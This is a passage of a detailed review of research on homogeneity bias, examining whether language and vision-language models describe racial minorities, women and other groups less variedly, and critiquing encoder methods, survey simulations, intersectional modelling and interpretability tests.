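In each of Lee and Lai's comparisons between White Americans and a minority group, the answers for White Americans were more varied in about half of the situations and less varied in the other half. The comparison of men and women was just as mixed.

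Lee and Lai then repeated the experiment with one change at a time. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the names with group labels, or the word "person" in the prompts with "individual". They checked how many of the 72 original differences between groups fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the new results. Only one did with GPT-3.5, one with group labels, and seven with "individual". They concluded that the bias is brittle and that earlier findings may have come from the encoders.

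This check was too strict, though. Lee and Lai redrew each group's names at random 1,000 times, and their confidence intervals are as narrow as if each redraw were a separate observation. For sports, the redraws ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 for White Americans and from 0.57 to 0.75 for Black Americans. Those ranges overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance. Yet the study reports an effect size of 1.31 with an interval of 1.22 to 1.41. Even a repeat of the same experiment with newly drawn names would usually give an effect size outside that interval.

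The ranges for Black and White Americans are clearly separate in only two of the 18 situations, preparing food and commuting, and the answers for Black Americans were more varied in both. Much of the apparent volatility may therefore be noise, and the study gives no sign of a consistent bias against racial minorities.

In one follow-up with more general prompts that didn't specify an activity, GPT-4's answers were consistently more varied for men than for women. There was still no consistent difference between racial groups.

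### How much the encoders could explain

In the founding study, the racial gap was in the same direction with all seven encoder settings. But these settings are not independent tests, because four use neighbouring layers of just two models and the other three are further-trained models of a similar kind.

Lee and colleagues also deleted all words for race and gender and encoded the texts again, since an encoder might score two texts as similar merely because both contain the words "African American". The gaps hardly changed, at 0.34 for African Americans, 0.28 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The labels alone therefore don't explain the result, though an encoder could still respond to other hints of race, such as a character's name.

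Lee and Lai's experiment doesn't prove that the encoders were responsible for the result either, because it also changed the model, how the group was signalled and the length of the answers. Their follow-ups reversed these changes one at a time, so none of them combined GPT-3.5 with group labels, as the original study had. One-word answers also lack phrasing and plot, and the longer texts may have been most alike in those respects.

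Measuring the same texts with and without an encoder would best settle the question. The topic counts come closest to this, and they don't show that texts about White Americans were more varied. ChatGPT probably phrased its texts about minorities more uniformly, but there is little evidence that it gave minority characters less varied lives.

### Whether "White American" is a fair baseline

The label "White American" causes a separate problem, because writers usually leave White people's race unstated. *When AI Describes Race?* finds a similar pattern in programs that caption photographs, which often treat White people as the default and mention other races explicitly.

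*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) presents a method based on this idea. A persona is an imagined person whom a prompt asks the model to describe or speak as. The method compares texts about a marked group with texts about an unmarked one, such as White people or men, and identifies the words that are significantly more common for the marked group. For example, "resilience" counts as marked if a model uses it far more often for Black women than for White women.

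Naming an identity in a prompt may by itself narrow the story a model writes. Writers mostly use the phrase "a Hispanic woman" when they think the woman's ethnicity is relevant, and their texts are often about ethnicity. A model that imitates those texts will write about heritage and family, even if it has learned plenty of detail about Hispanic women's jobs and personalities.

The label "White American" may have narrowed ChatGPT's texts in the same way, so Lee and colleagues suspect their experiment understates the bias. Those texts concentrated heavily on a few topics, which fits this view.

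But the unusual label could also have made the texts more varied. A model's training data contains fewer standard ways to continue an unusual phrase, so its continuations may vary more. In one of ChatGPT's stories about a White American man, he has white hair, perhaps because the model applied the label to his hair. Researchers could test both possibilities by adding prompts about "an American man", with no race given.

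In Lee and Lai's single-word test, names produced no consistent racial gap in how varied the answers were. With labels, the average effect sizes suggested much more varied answers for White Americans than for Asian Americans (5.27, compared with 0.29 for names) or Hispanic Americans (3.95, compared with −0.47). However, the results differed so much between situations that neither label average was statistically significant.

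### Self-descriptions from five newer models

Lee and Jeon later found homogeneity bias in text from six models newer than GPT-3.5. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested more groups, using five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as women, men and nonbinary people from five racial or ethnic groups. Some prompts signalled the group with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", while others used a label, such as "a Hispanic woman".

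The study removed identity words that the models had repeated from the prompt, then used an encoder to measure how much the texts within each group differed from one another. Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were generally the least varied, and those by men were among the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas produced less varied texts than other racial and ethnic groups. The published scores are rescaled within each model, so they show how the groups rank but not how large the gaps are.

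The ranking doesn't match the original study, in which Hispanic Americans had the smallest gap of the three minorities. It doesn't follow group size either, since Hispanic Americans outnumber Asian Americans. The same groups had the most marked words, such as "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men, "vibrant" and "heritage" for Hispanic women, and "identity" and "gender" for nonbinary people.

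Naming the group seems to contribute to this. Prompts with surnames led to fewer marked words than prompts with labels in all five models, and to more varied self-descriptions in most of them. In the clearest example, an English prompt asked OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, to think of a Hispanic person, and almost 99% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When the prompt gave a surname instead, all of them were in English.

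However, part of the advantage of names may come from the study's design, which used ten surnames per group but only one label. More varied prompts would probably lead to more varied answers anyway. Models also sometimes misread surnames that are common among Black Americans as French, and described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Such a story makes the answers more varied but doesn't show that the model represents Black Americans in more detail.

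If the capacity argument is right, larger models should lose less detail. In this study, however, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, produced the least varied self-descriptions. The smallest model, a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion, produced the most varied. The models were also trained differently, so size may not be the cause of this difference, but limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for the uniform texts.

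### Stories about photographs of faces

Researchers can avoid labels and names by showing a face to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, used photographs of ten Black men, ten Black women, ten White men and ten White women, all with neutral expressions and the same lighting and background. Four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2, wrote fifty 50-word stories about a typical day in each person's life.

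The racial gap reversed in three of the four models, where stories about White people were more alike than stories about Black people by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The fourth model showed no significant difference. In all four, stories about women were more alike than stories about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations.

One would expect this reversal if racial labels had caused the gap in ChatGPT's texts. But the models, the task and the method of signalling race all differed from those in the original study, so the reversal could have another cause. The result also bears on the dispute about encoders, because the researchers used the same three sentence encoders that had rated ChatGPT's texts about minorities as more alike. It shows that these encoders don't do so for every set of texts, though they might still do so when a text makes the person's race obvious, as ChatGPT's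 often did.

The gender gap is harder to attribute to labels, because these prompts didn't mention gender. It is also much larger than in ChatGPT's texts.

The researchers also asked 415 people how male, female, Black or White each face looked. Stories were more alike for faces that looked more typically male or female. Stories were not more alike in any model for faces that looked more typical of their race, and in Llama 3.2 they were slightly more varied.

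Stereotyping also did not always go along with less variety. All four models wrote about basketball more often for Black people than for White people, even though their stories about Black people were at least as varied overall. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men, but no topic was consistently more or less common for women across the models.

### The same face with more or less typically Black features

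Photographs of different people vary in many ways besides race. Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, controlled for this with computer-generated faces. They used ten fictional men and ten fictional women, each in two versions, one with more typically Black features than the other. Three models wrote 50 stories about each image.

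Stories about the faces with more typically Black features were more alike in every model, by 0.044 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini, 0.15 in GPT-4 Turbo and 0.080 in Llama 3.2. These differences are small, and even at the largest, 0.15, a random pair of stories about such faces would be more alike than a random pair about the other faces only about 54% of the time.

In two of the models, the effect appeared almost entirely in stories about women. The results imply a gap of about 0.09 for women in GPT-4o mini and 0.19 in Llama 3.2, but roughly zero for men in both. Stories about women were also more alike than stories about men, by 0.63 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini and 0.40 in Llama 3.2. A difference of 0.63 means that a random pair of stories about women would be more similar than a random pair about men about 67% of the time. The paper also reports a gender gap of 0.15 for GPT-4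 Turbo, but every number in that analysis is identical to the corresponding number in the analysis of facial features, which suggests a copying error.

This experiment compares Black faces with other Black faces, so it doesn't need "White American" as a baseline, but it has two other weaknesses. First, human raters didn't classify all the faces as Black. Some versions with less typical features looked racially ambiguous to them, and if the models assigned those faces to several racial groups, that alone could have made the stories more varied. Second, the analysis assumed that more typical features have the same effect on every face, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 20 fictional people can justify.

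An earlier paper, *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), shouldn't count as evidence because Lee withdrew it in November 2024. It had seemed to support the same conclusion, reporting that GPT-4V wrote more uniform stories about Black people and women, especially those with more typical features.

### Pictures from image generators

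In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested three image generators, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Their 150 prompts asked for a person with a certain occupation, surname or home, in the style of an ID photo, and never mentioned race. They collected 100 images for each prompt from each generator. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

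The researchers used two encoders. One, called CLIP, captures a picture's overall appearance, including its style and composition, while the other captures facial features. For each racial group, they calculated

$$\text{homogeneity gap}=\bar{s}_{\text{within}}-\bar{s}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine similarity between images of the same group, and $\bar{s}_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity between that group's images and other groups' images.

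In all three generators, images that Gemini classified as Black resembled one another more than images of any other group did. The gap was clearest in Flux Schnell, at 0.110. The prompts contained no racial labels, so markedness in the prompt can't explain this result.

The prompts may still have contributed to the gap if most of the images classified as Black came from a few prompts, such as those for people from Memphis, since these images would resemble one another partly because they shared a prompt. Only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 images were classified as Black. The face encoder may also add to the gap, because Bultygov and colleagues found that such models tend to place faces of people who aren't White slightly closer together. This effect is probably too small to account for the whole gap.

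The homogeneity gap can also be misleading, because a large gap may mean only that a group looks different from the others. Suppose the average similarity within each of two groups is 0.5, but the first group's similarity to other groups is 0.4 and the second's is 0.3. The second group's gap is twice as large (0.2 compared with 0.1), although its members are just as varied.

Generated faces with darker skin were also more similar to one another. In Imagen, faces in the darkest skin-tone range had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 in the next range, but the 0.405 figure comes from only 40 images. In Flux Schnell, the average was 0.342 for the darkest faces and 0.251 for the lightest.

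For images classified as Asian, the gap in overall appearance was larger than the gap in facial features (0.088 versus 0.065 in Stable Diffusion, and 0.106 versus 0.083 in Imagen). Mucher and colleagues take this to mean that the images were more alike in style than in facial features. But a difference of 0.02 between two encoders is hard to interpret, because each encoder has its own typical range of scores. Comparing groups with the same encoder is safer. In Stable Diffusion, the facial gap was 0.107 for White people and 0.065 for Asian people, so by this measure its White faces were more uniform than its Asian faces.

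## How simulated groups compare with real survey respondents

A model that portrays one group as more uniform than another may be accurate, because the real groups could differ in the same way. Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of another support a policy. The chance that two random members disagree is 18% in the first group and 50% in the second. A model that reproduced these figures would accurately portray the first group as more uniform.

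Most studies of generated stories have no human texts to compare with. Surveys provide human answers, from thousands of people who also stated their race, religion or income. Researchers prompt a model to answer the same questions as a member of a group, then compare its answers with those of real members. If the questions are multiple-choice, researchers can compare the answers without an encoder.

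### Flatter answers for every group

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, released in 2024 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared written answers from people and language models. They recruited 3,200 Americans online, 200 for each of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each group, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The questions covered what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society, and political topics such as immigration. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered each question 100 times in the role of a member of each group.

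The researchers measured diversity in four ways. They calculated how much of each answer's wording was rare among the group's other answers, the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, and the embeddings' total variance. They also placed each answer on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal, and counted how many points the group's answers covered.

The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When models answered as nonbinary people, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant described using both he/him and they/them.

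The five-point measure may exaggerate the gap, because participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated all of the models' answers, and a single rater may use fewer points on the scale than a hundred people do. The other three measures avoid this problem. Some participants also seem to have used a language model to answer, which would make the human answers look less varied than they should. One researcher checked four groups by hand and found up to seven apparent cases among the 100 members of each group.

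The study is good evidence that models flatten groups in general, but the pattern held for majorities as well as minorities, and the study reports no test of whether the gap is larger for minorities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that flattening does more harm to marginalised groups because others have long portrayed them as one-dimensional. The harm could be greater for these groups even if models flatten every group equally.

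Later reviews are cautious on this point. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) says only that variance is "potentially" lower for historically disadvantaged groups. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that the field has no standard benchmark for variety within groups, so these claims are provisional.

The outsiders' answers help test whether models copy outsiders' view of a group. On the question about life in America, the researchers made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity for each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. White people aren't a minority in number or status, so if models do adopt outsiders' views, they don't do so only for minorities. The researchers suggest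 that people of other races are more likely than White people to mention that someone is White.

### How much variety survives

Multiple-choice surveys show a similar loss of variety, though the size of the loss varies greatly between studies. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The simulated answers always varied less than the real ones, with about 24% of their variance overall. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study of 22 questions, simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did.

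Language models may lose less of the variety in people's answers than some other statistical methods do. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that, on a survey in Mandarin, language models kept 84% to 85% of the variety in real respondents' answers, compared with 72% for a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees.

Very different methods might lose variety partly because the best way to guess an individual's opinion is to always give the group's most common answer. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) make this argument in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, after finding that GPT-4 and three Llama models underrepresented less common opinions on abortion and immigration within American subgroups. If 60% of a group holds one view and 40% holds another, always giving the majority view matches a random member 60% of the time, while giving each view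 in its true proportion matches 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

This explanation predicts that models will understate how much opinions vary within every group, whatever its size or status. The effect would be largest for evenly divided groups, because their opinions vary the most.

But, as with the birth cities of invented people, training a model to predict text rewards it for giving each answer its true probability. The model's tendency to favour common answers must therefore come from something else, such as later training on human preferences or the way a prompt asks for the answer. The same objection applies to Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's claim that the standard training objective causes flattening.

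Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared how much a model's answers and real people's answers varied within ten subgroups, including women, men, Germans, Latin Americans, liberals and conservatives. They asked phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey and collected 500 answers to each. Without a persona, the model's answers already tended to vary less than people's. Telling it to answer as a member of a subgroup reduced the variance further in every subgroup, often because the model gave the same answer almost every time. A version fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each subgroup often gave answers that varied more than those of real people. None of the subgroups was a racial group, so the study can't show whether models understate variation more for racial minorities than for racial majorities.

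### Too much difference between groups

A model can also lose variety within groups by treating group membership as too important. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

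$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups}+\text{variation within groups}}$$

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. Differences among people with the same political views accounted for the rest, which was about 90% of the variation in the real answers and 31% to 40% in the simulated ones.

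That example is extreme. On the American survey, the median increase in this share was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The share within groups can also fall without the groups becoming more uniform, if a model exaggerates the differences between them. And Chen and colleagues calculated one figure for all political or racial groups together, so it can't show whether Black Americans lost more variety than White Americans.

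Models also sometimes produce differences between groups that real respondents don't show. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated Black respondents reported keeping their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents did. Among real respondents, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found that such mistakes are common. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into up to 687 groups by country, age, sex, education and other traits. Then they checked whether the pairs of groups that differed most in reality also differed most in the simulation. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the median correlation was only about 0.06. Even models that produced enough difference between groups usually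 assigned it to the wrong ones.

The study builds on work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models misrepresent different groups depending on the model and the topic. This counts against the idea that models consistently portray minorities worse than majorities, although the groups were not defined by race or religion.

### What happens when a person belongs to two groups

People belong to many groups at once. To represent Black Americans in detail, a model should distinguish Black Republicans from other Black Americans and from other Republicans. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether eight models can combine identities in this way.

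The researchers used 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel survey, conducted between 2017 and 2021. For each question, they calculated how every group with at least 20 respondents had actually answered, defining groups by one, two or three features such as race, religion, party and income. They then asked each model to imagine 1,000 people with the same features and say how many would choose each answer.

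One question asked how much people worried about paying their bills.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Respondents earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Difference in percentage points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

22% of real high earners would have to change their answers to match the whole population. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers in roughly the right direction, but by 55%. On a question about job worries, real Hispanic respondents' answers differed from the population's by 23%, but the model gave identical answers for Hispanic people and the average American.

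Now suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a certain religion are 10 points more likely than average to worry a lot and 10 points less likely not to worry at all. If the effects of income and religion simply add up, the answers of high earners of that religion should split 22%, 43% and 35%. A model that did not account for religion would give the same 12%, 43% and 45% as for high earners overall.

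Among real survey respondents, adding up the differences associated with each of two features comes close to predicting how people with both features answer. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that these predictions were off by about 6% of respondents on average, while GPT-4o-mini's simulations of the same groups were off by about 24%.

Most of that gap comes from the model's mistakes about single features, so a large error doesn't prove that the model ignored one of the two features. To check whether it did, the researchers examined the pattern of its errors. Suppose the model's figures for high earners are off by +10, −10 and 0 points on the three answers, and its figures for the religious group are off by 0, +10 and −10. If the model uses both features, its errors for high earners of that religion should resemble the sum, +10, 0 and −10. If it uses only income, they should resemble its errors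 for high earners in general. Errors of +9, −8 and −1 would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the income pattern and 0.59 with the sum, which would suggest that the model used only income.

For GPT-4o-mini, a single feature won 78.4% of these contests. It could win many by luck, because two single features compete against one sum and the model's answers vary from run to run. To allow for this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos created artificial cases from the model's own errors and added the random variation they had measured in repeated runs. A single feature won 40.3% of contests when they built the cases by adding both features' errors, and 84.3% when they used only one. The real result is therefore

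$$\frac{78.4-40.3}{84.3-40.3}\approx 0.87$$

of the way from combining both features to using only one. (The contest can't distinguish a model that ignores the second feature from one that gives it very little weight.)

The other seven models gave similar results, with a single feature winning between 75.3% and 81.2% of contests. For the two released in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 79.1% and 77.8%, though the researchers tested them on only two of the 15 waves. Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account made almost no difference. With three features, the full sum won at most 10% of contests, compared with an expected 67.2% if GPT-4o-mini had combined all three.

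### Which identity the models drop

Models tend to drop race and religion, although these usually shift real people's answers the most. When a model kept only one feature, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared it with the one that mattered more among real respondents. The five models they tested most fully kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than they should have, religion 5.0 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often.

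The table shows the same comparison for particular identities in GPT-4o-mini. A negative number means the model kept an identity less often than that identity's real influence would justify.

| Identity | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jewish | −23.0 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Mixed-race | −19.3 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
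| White | +16.3 |

A model that picked one of the two features at random could produce much the same table, including its apparent bias against minorities. White people make up most of the US population, so their answers are close to the national average, and being White is rarely the stronger influence, while being Black or Jewish often is. Random picking would therefore keep "White" too often and "Black" or "Jewish" too rarely. The five models came close to picking at random, keeping each kind of feature in roughly half of its pairings regardless of how much it influenced real people's answers. Chance may also exaggerate the table's pattern, since a small group's measured answers can differ from the average just because few people answered.

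Random picking doesn't fully explain the tendency. In a version of the contest that used only simulated answers, race won 39% of the time and religion 35%, while age won 63%. The tendency also seems to come from the training text, at least in the two open models where the researchers could check. In Llama-3.1-8B, race was already 10.8 points below its proper level before the model was trained on instructions or human preferences, and that training barely changed the figure. The two models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also underused race, by 6.2 and 8.0 points respectively.

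But a model that ignores race can still distinguish between members of a racial group. If it uses only a Black high earner's income, it treats that person like a White high earner but still distinguishes them from poorer Black Americans. It would lose the differences among Black Americans if it kept race and ignored income. The table therefore shows that models lose detail about how minorities differ from the majority, but it isn't evidence that they represent less variety within minorities.

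The study also looked only at the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the dropped identity is missing from their hidden states or present there but unused. All the questions were multiple-choice and came from American surveys in English, and some of the models' errors may reflect real changes in opinion since 2021. The data are percentages for whole groups, so they show little about how members of a group differ from one another. Two groups could have identical percentages even if people in one all had the same reason for their answers and people in the other had many different reasons.

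### Playing one person or describing a thousand

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers varied more within groups than real answers did, the opposite of flattening. Their entropy was 0.18 higher for groups defined by one feature and 0.23 higher for groups defined by three. For comparison, entropy rises by 0.19 when a group's answers go from an 80–20 split to an even one. The difference fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 when the researchers excluded refusals to answer, which the model predicted too often.

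Differences in prompting may explain much of this conflict. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had models play one person at a time, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked models to describe 1,000 people at once. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos also had models play individuals, the answers were more concentrated.

Chen and colleagues tried both approaches with the same models and questions. They measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On the American survey, the distance was between 0.06 and 0.09 when the models gave single answers, and between 0.01 and 0.02 when they gave a probability for each answer.

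A model that gives similar answers when it plays individual members of a group may therefore still have stored how divided the group is. But spreading 1,000 imaginary members widely across the answers doesn't prove that it has, since a model that knew nothing about the group could divide them evenly.

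## Whether internal detail causes stereotyped output

If a model's stories about Hispanic Americans are more alike than its stories about White Americans, storing less detail about Hispanic Americans is only one possible cause. The model may instead concentrate probability on fewer next words when it writes about them. It may store plenty of detail about them but not use it. Later training to give answers that people like may also have made all of the model's writing less varied, with the largest effect on these stories.

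More than one of these explanations can be true. A model calculates the probability of each next word from its hidden states, so storing less detail about a group could make it more certain about which word comes next. Evidence of greater certainty therefore wouldn't rule out that the model stores less detail.

The design of the original experiment also rules out one explanation for its result. ChatGPT wrote 500 texts from each prompt, and a model starts from the same hidden states whenever it reads the same prompt. The stories diverge only after random sampling picks different words. Since the prompt didn't describe 500 different people, closeness between the model's hidden states for different people can't have made the stories alike. Coarse storage could only have made them alike less directly, by narrowing the range of people the model made up.

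### Certainty about the next word

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed that models write more uniformly about some groups because they are more certain about each token. They used 30 sets of computer-generated faces, half men and half women. Each set had one version that people mostly saw as Black and another mostly seen as White. Four vision-language models wrote 50 stories about each image, each 50 tokens long. At every token, Lee and Jeon recorded the probabilities of the 20 likeliest options and calculated the entropy, this time in bits (base-2 logarithms).

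| Model | Average entropy, White faces | Difference for Black faces | Difference for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.07 | −0.039* | −0.022* |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.00 | −0.055* | −0.087* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | −0.006 | +0.008 |
| Ovis1.6 | 1.17 | +0.019* | −0.003 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 fit the proposal, but GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference in entropy, and Ovis1.6 had higher entropy for Black faces than for White ones. Even the significant differences are small. GPT-4 Turbo's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 2.10 equally likely tokens for White faces and 2.04 for Black faces.

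Greater certainty also wasn't reliably associated with more uniform stories. In Lee, Jeon and colleagues' later study of photographed faces, stories about Black people were no more alike than stories about White people in any of the four models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2. The two studies used different faces, so their results are only loosely comparable.

In May 2025, Lee and Jeon replaced their paper with a version that reached the opposite conclusion, titled *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*. According to its table of results, five of the six models tested wrote more uniformly about the racial minority, although its text describes two of the models differently. Token entropy hardly differed between groups. Dhingra's survey of research on variety in model output, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), still cites Lee and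 Jeon for the earlier finding that text about minorities is more deterministic.

The revised paper suggests that researchers should look to what models learn about groups instead of how they sample words. But equal entropy doesn't show that representation is the cause, because a model can use the same amount of uncertainty in different ways. The entropy of a story has two parts:

$$H(\text{story})=H(\text{content})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{content})$$

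Suppose a model writes one-sentence stories about two groups and chooses evenly among the options in this table. The entropies use natural logarithms.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible professions | 10 | 2 |
| Ways to word each one | 2 | 10 |
| Entropy from content | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Entropy from wording | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Total entropy | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Chance that two stories differ in profession | 0.9 | 0.5 |

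The total entropy is the same, but Group B's characters have much less varied lives. In real stories, wording probably accounts for most of the entropy. At 1.07 bits per token, a 50-token story has as much variety as 13 quadrillion equally likely stories, and most of those are presumably different wordings of far fewer plots. The plots could therefore lose much of their variety with little change in total entropy.

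Lee and Jeon acknowledged in the first version of their paper that token probabilities don't capture meaning, and suggested grouping tokens by meaning before calculating entropy. The revised version no longer lists this limitation.

The revised result counts against the idea that models have fewer ways to continue a story about a minority. Stories about some groups are still more alike than stories about others, so the model must spread its probability over a different mix of stories for each group. Storing less detail about a group could cause this, but so could training text that describes the group narrowly, or a racial label that makes the model write about race.

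### Whether a model uses what it stores about groups

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared what a model stores about groups with what it answers when playing their members. The study covers 169 groups of Americans, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani calculated how differently real members had answered questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, then gave the open model Mistral-7B a description of each group and measured how far apart the two groups' hidden states were.

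If the model has an accurate internal map of American opinion, groups that answer differently should lie further apart. The score for this is a rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\big(\{D^{\text{survey}}_{ij}\},\{D^{\text{model}}_{ij}\}\big)$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between groups $i$ and $j$. A score of 1 would mean the model ranks all differences between groups correctly.

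Robbani calculated this score at 1,089 places in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. With so many places, one will match the survey fairly well by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still averaged between 0.21 and 0.32. Robbani therefore chose the best head using some of the prompts or groups and scored it on the rest.

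The table gives these scores and the results of two tests of whether the model uses the information. Each range comes from two ways of correcting for chance.

| Groups defined by | Match with real differences | Shift in answers when the identity changes, as a share of the model's error | *p*-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59 to 0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 to 0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
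| Religion and party | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41 to 0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 to 0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 to 0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

The map is best for age and party and worst for race and religion. Its quality for these last two also depends on how the description is worded. The best head scored 0.16 with one wording and 0.45 with another. Three related models from another family built on Qwen3-8B had the same weakness.

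Some of the match may only reflect similar wording, because the phrases for neighbouring levels of education or income resemble each other, and people at those levels also tend to hold similar opinions. When Robbani controlled for similar wording, the score of one head that did well across all six sets fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income, and was no longer statistically significant for race and religion.

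**Changing the identity.** The model's answers barely depend on which group it is supposed to represent. Robbani measured the effect of changing the description from group A to group B as

$$d(\hat{p}_A,p_B)-d(\hat{p}_B,p_B)$$

where $\hat{p}_A$ and $\hat{p}_B$ are the model's answers in each role, $p_B$ is how the real members of group B answered, and $d$ is the distance between two sets of answers. The result averaged about 0.004, while the model's typical error was about 0.37, so the change removed less than 2% of the error. The percentages in the table come from a different set of questions and average 3.2%.

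In one example, the answers of real Americans aged 18 to 29 differed from those of Americans aged 50 to 64 by 11 percentage points, while the model's answers for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points.

The formula counts only movement towards group B's real answers, so a model that exaggerated a stereotype could change its answers a lot and still score near zero. Robbani also read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and a model might distinguish the groups more clearly when writing freely.

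Robbani then used activation patching to test whether particular parts of the model affect its answers. The method replaces part of the model's hidden state for one group with the corresponding part for another. If the model uses the information stored there, its answers should move towards the second group's real answers.

Patching one to three heads at the last token changed nothing. Robbani then replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer at the words that give the person's identity, so that the change could affect everything the model read afterwards. In layer 11, after correction for the number of tests, this had a statistically significant effect only for race and ideology, where it moved the answers 42% as far as changing the whole description did. The figure for age and party was 41%, but that effect could be due to chance.

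The clearest evidence that the model uses its map comes from one of the less accurate maps. No result from the two most accurate maps remained significant after the correction. This suggests that storing accurate information about groups is not enough to make a model use it.

However, Robbani tested only twelve pairs of groups for each combination of attributes, and patched one layer at a time except in one test of two layers together. If the model keeps copies of information in many layers, replacing one copy may have little effect even though the information matters.

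Adding a survey question to the prompt also changes the map. The match fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion. So some of the information that the model seemed not to use may not have been available in the same form when it answered. But the new scores didn't predict the effect of patching either.

Intervening on a single component can make a model's answers less accurate. When Robbani patched only the head that had done well across all six sets, the answers for race and religion moved away from the truth in all 12 pairs, compared with a control. Shuffling the numbers in the patch changed the answers twice as much, but in no consistent direction.

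Robbani also trained a probe to predict a group's survey answers from that same head. The probe's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own answers.

Most of the improvement comes from the probe's training data rather than from information about groups that the model encodes but leaves out of its answers. The probe was trained on other groups' real answers to the same questions, so it could learn how Americans in general answer each one. For age and party, the model's answers had an error of 0.300, and a probe reduced it to 0.211. Averaging the other groups' real answers, without using the model at all, reduced it to 0.133.

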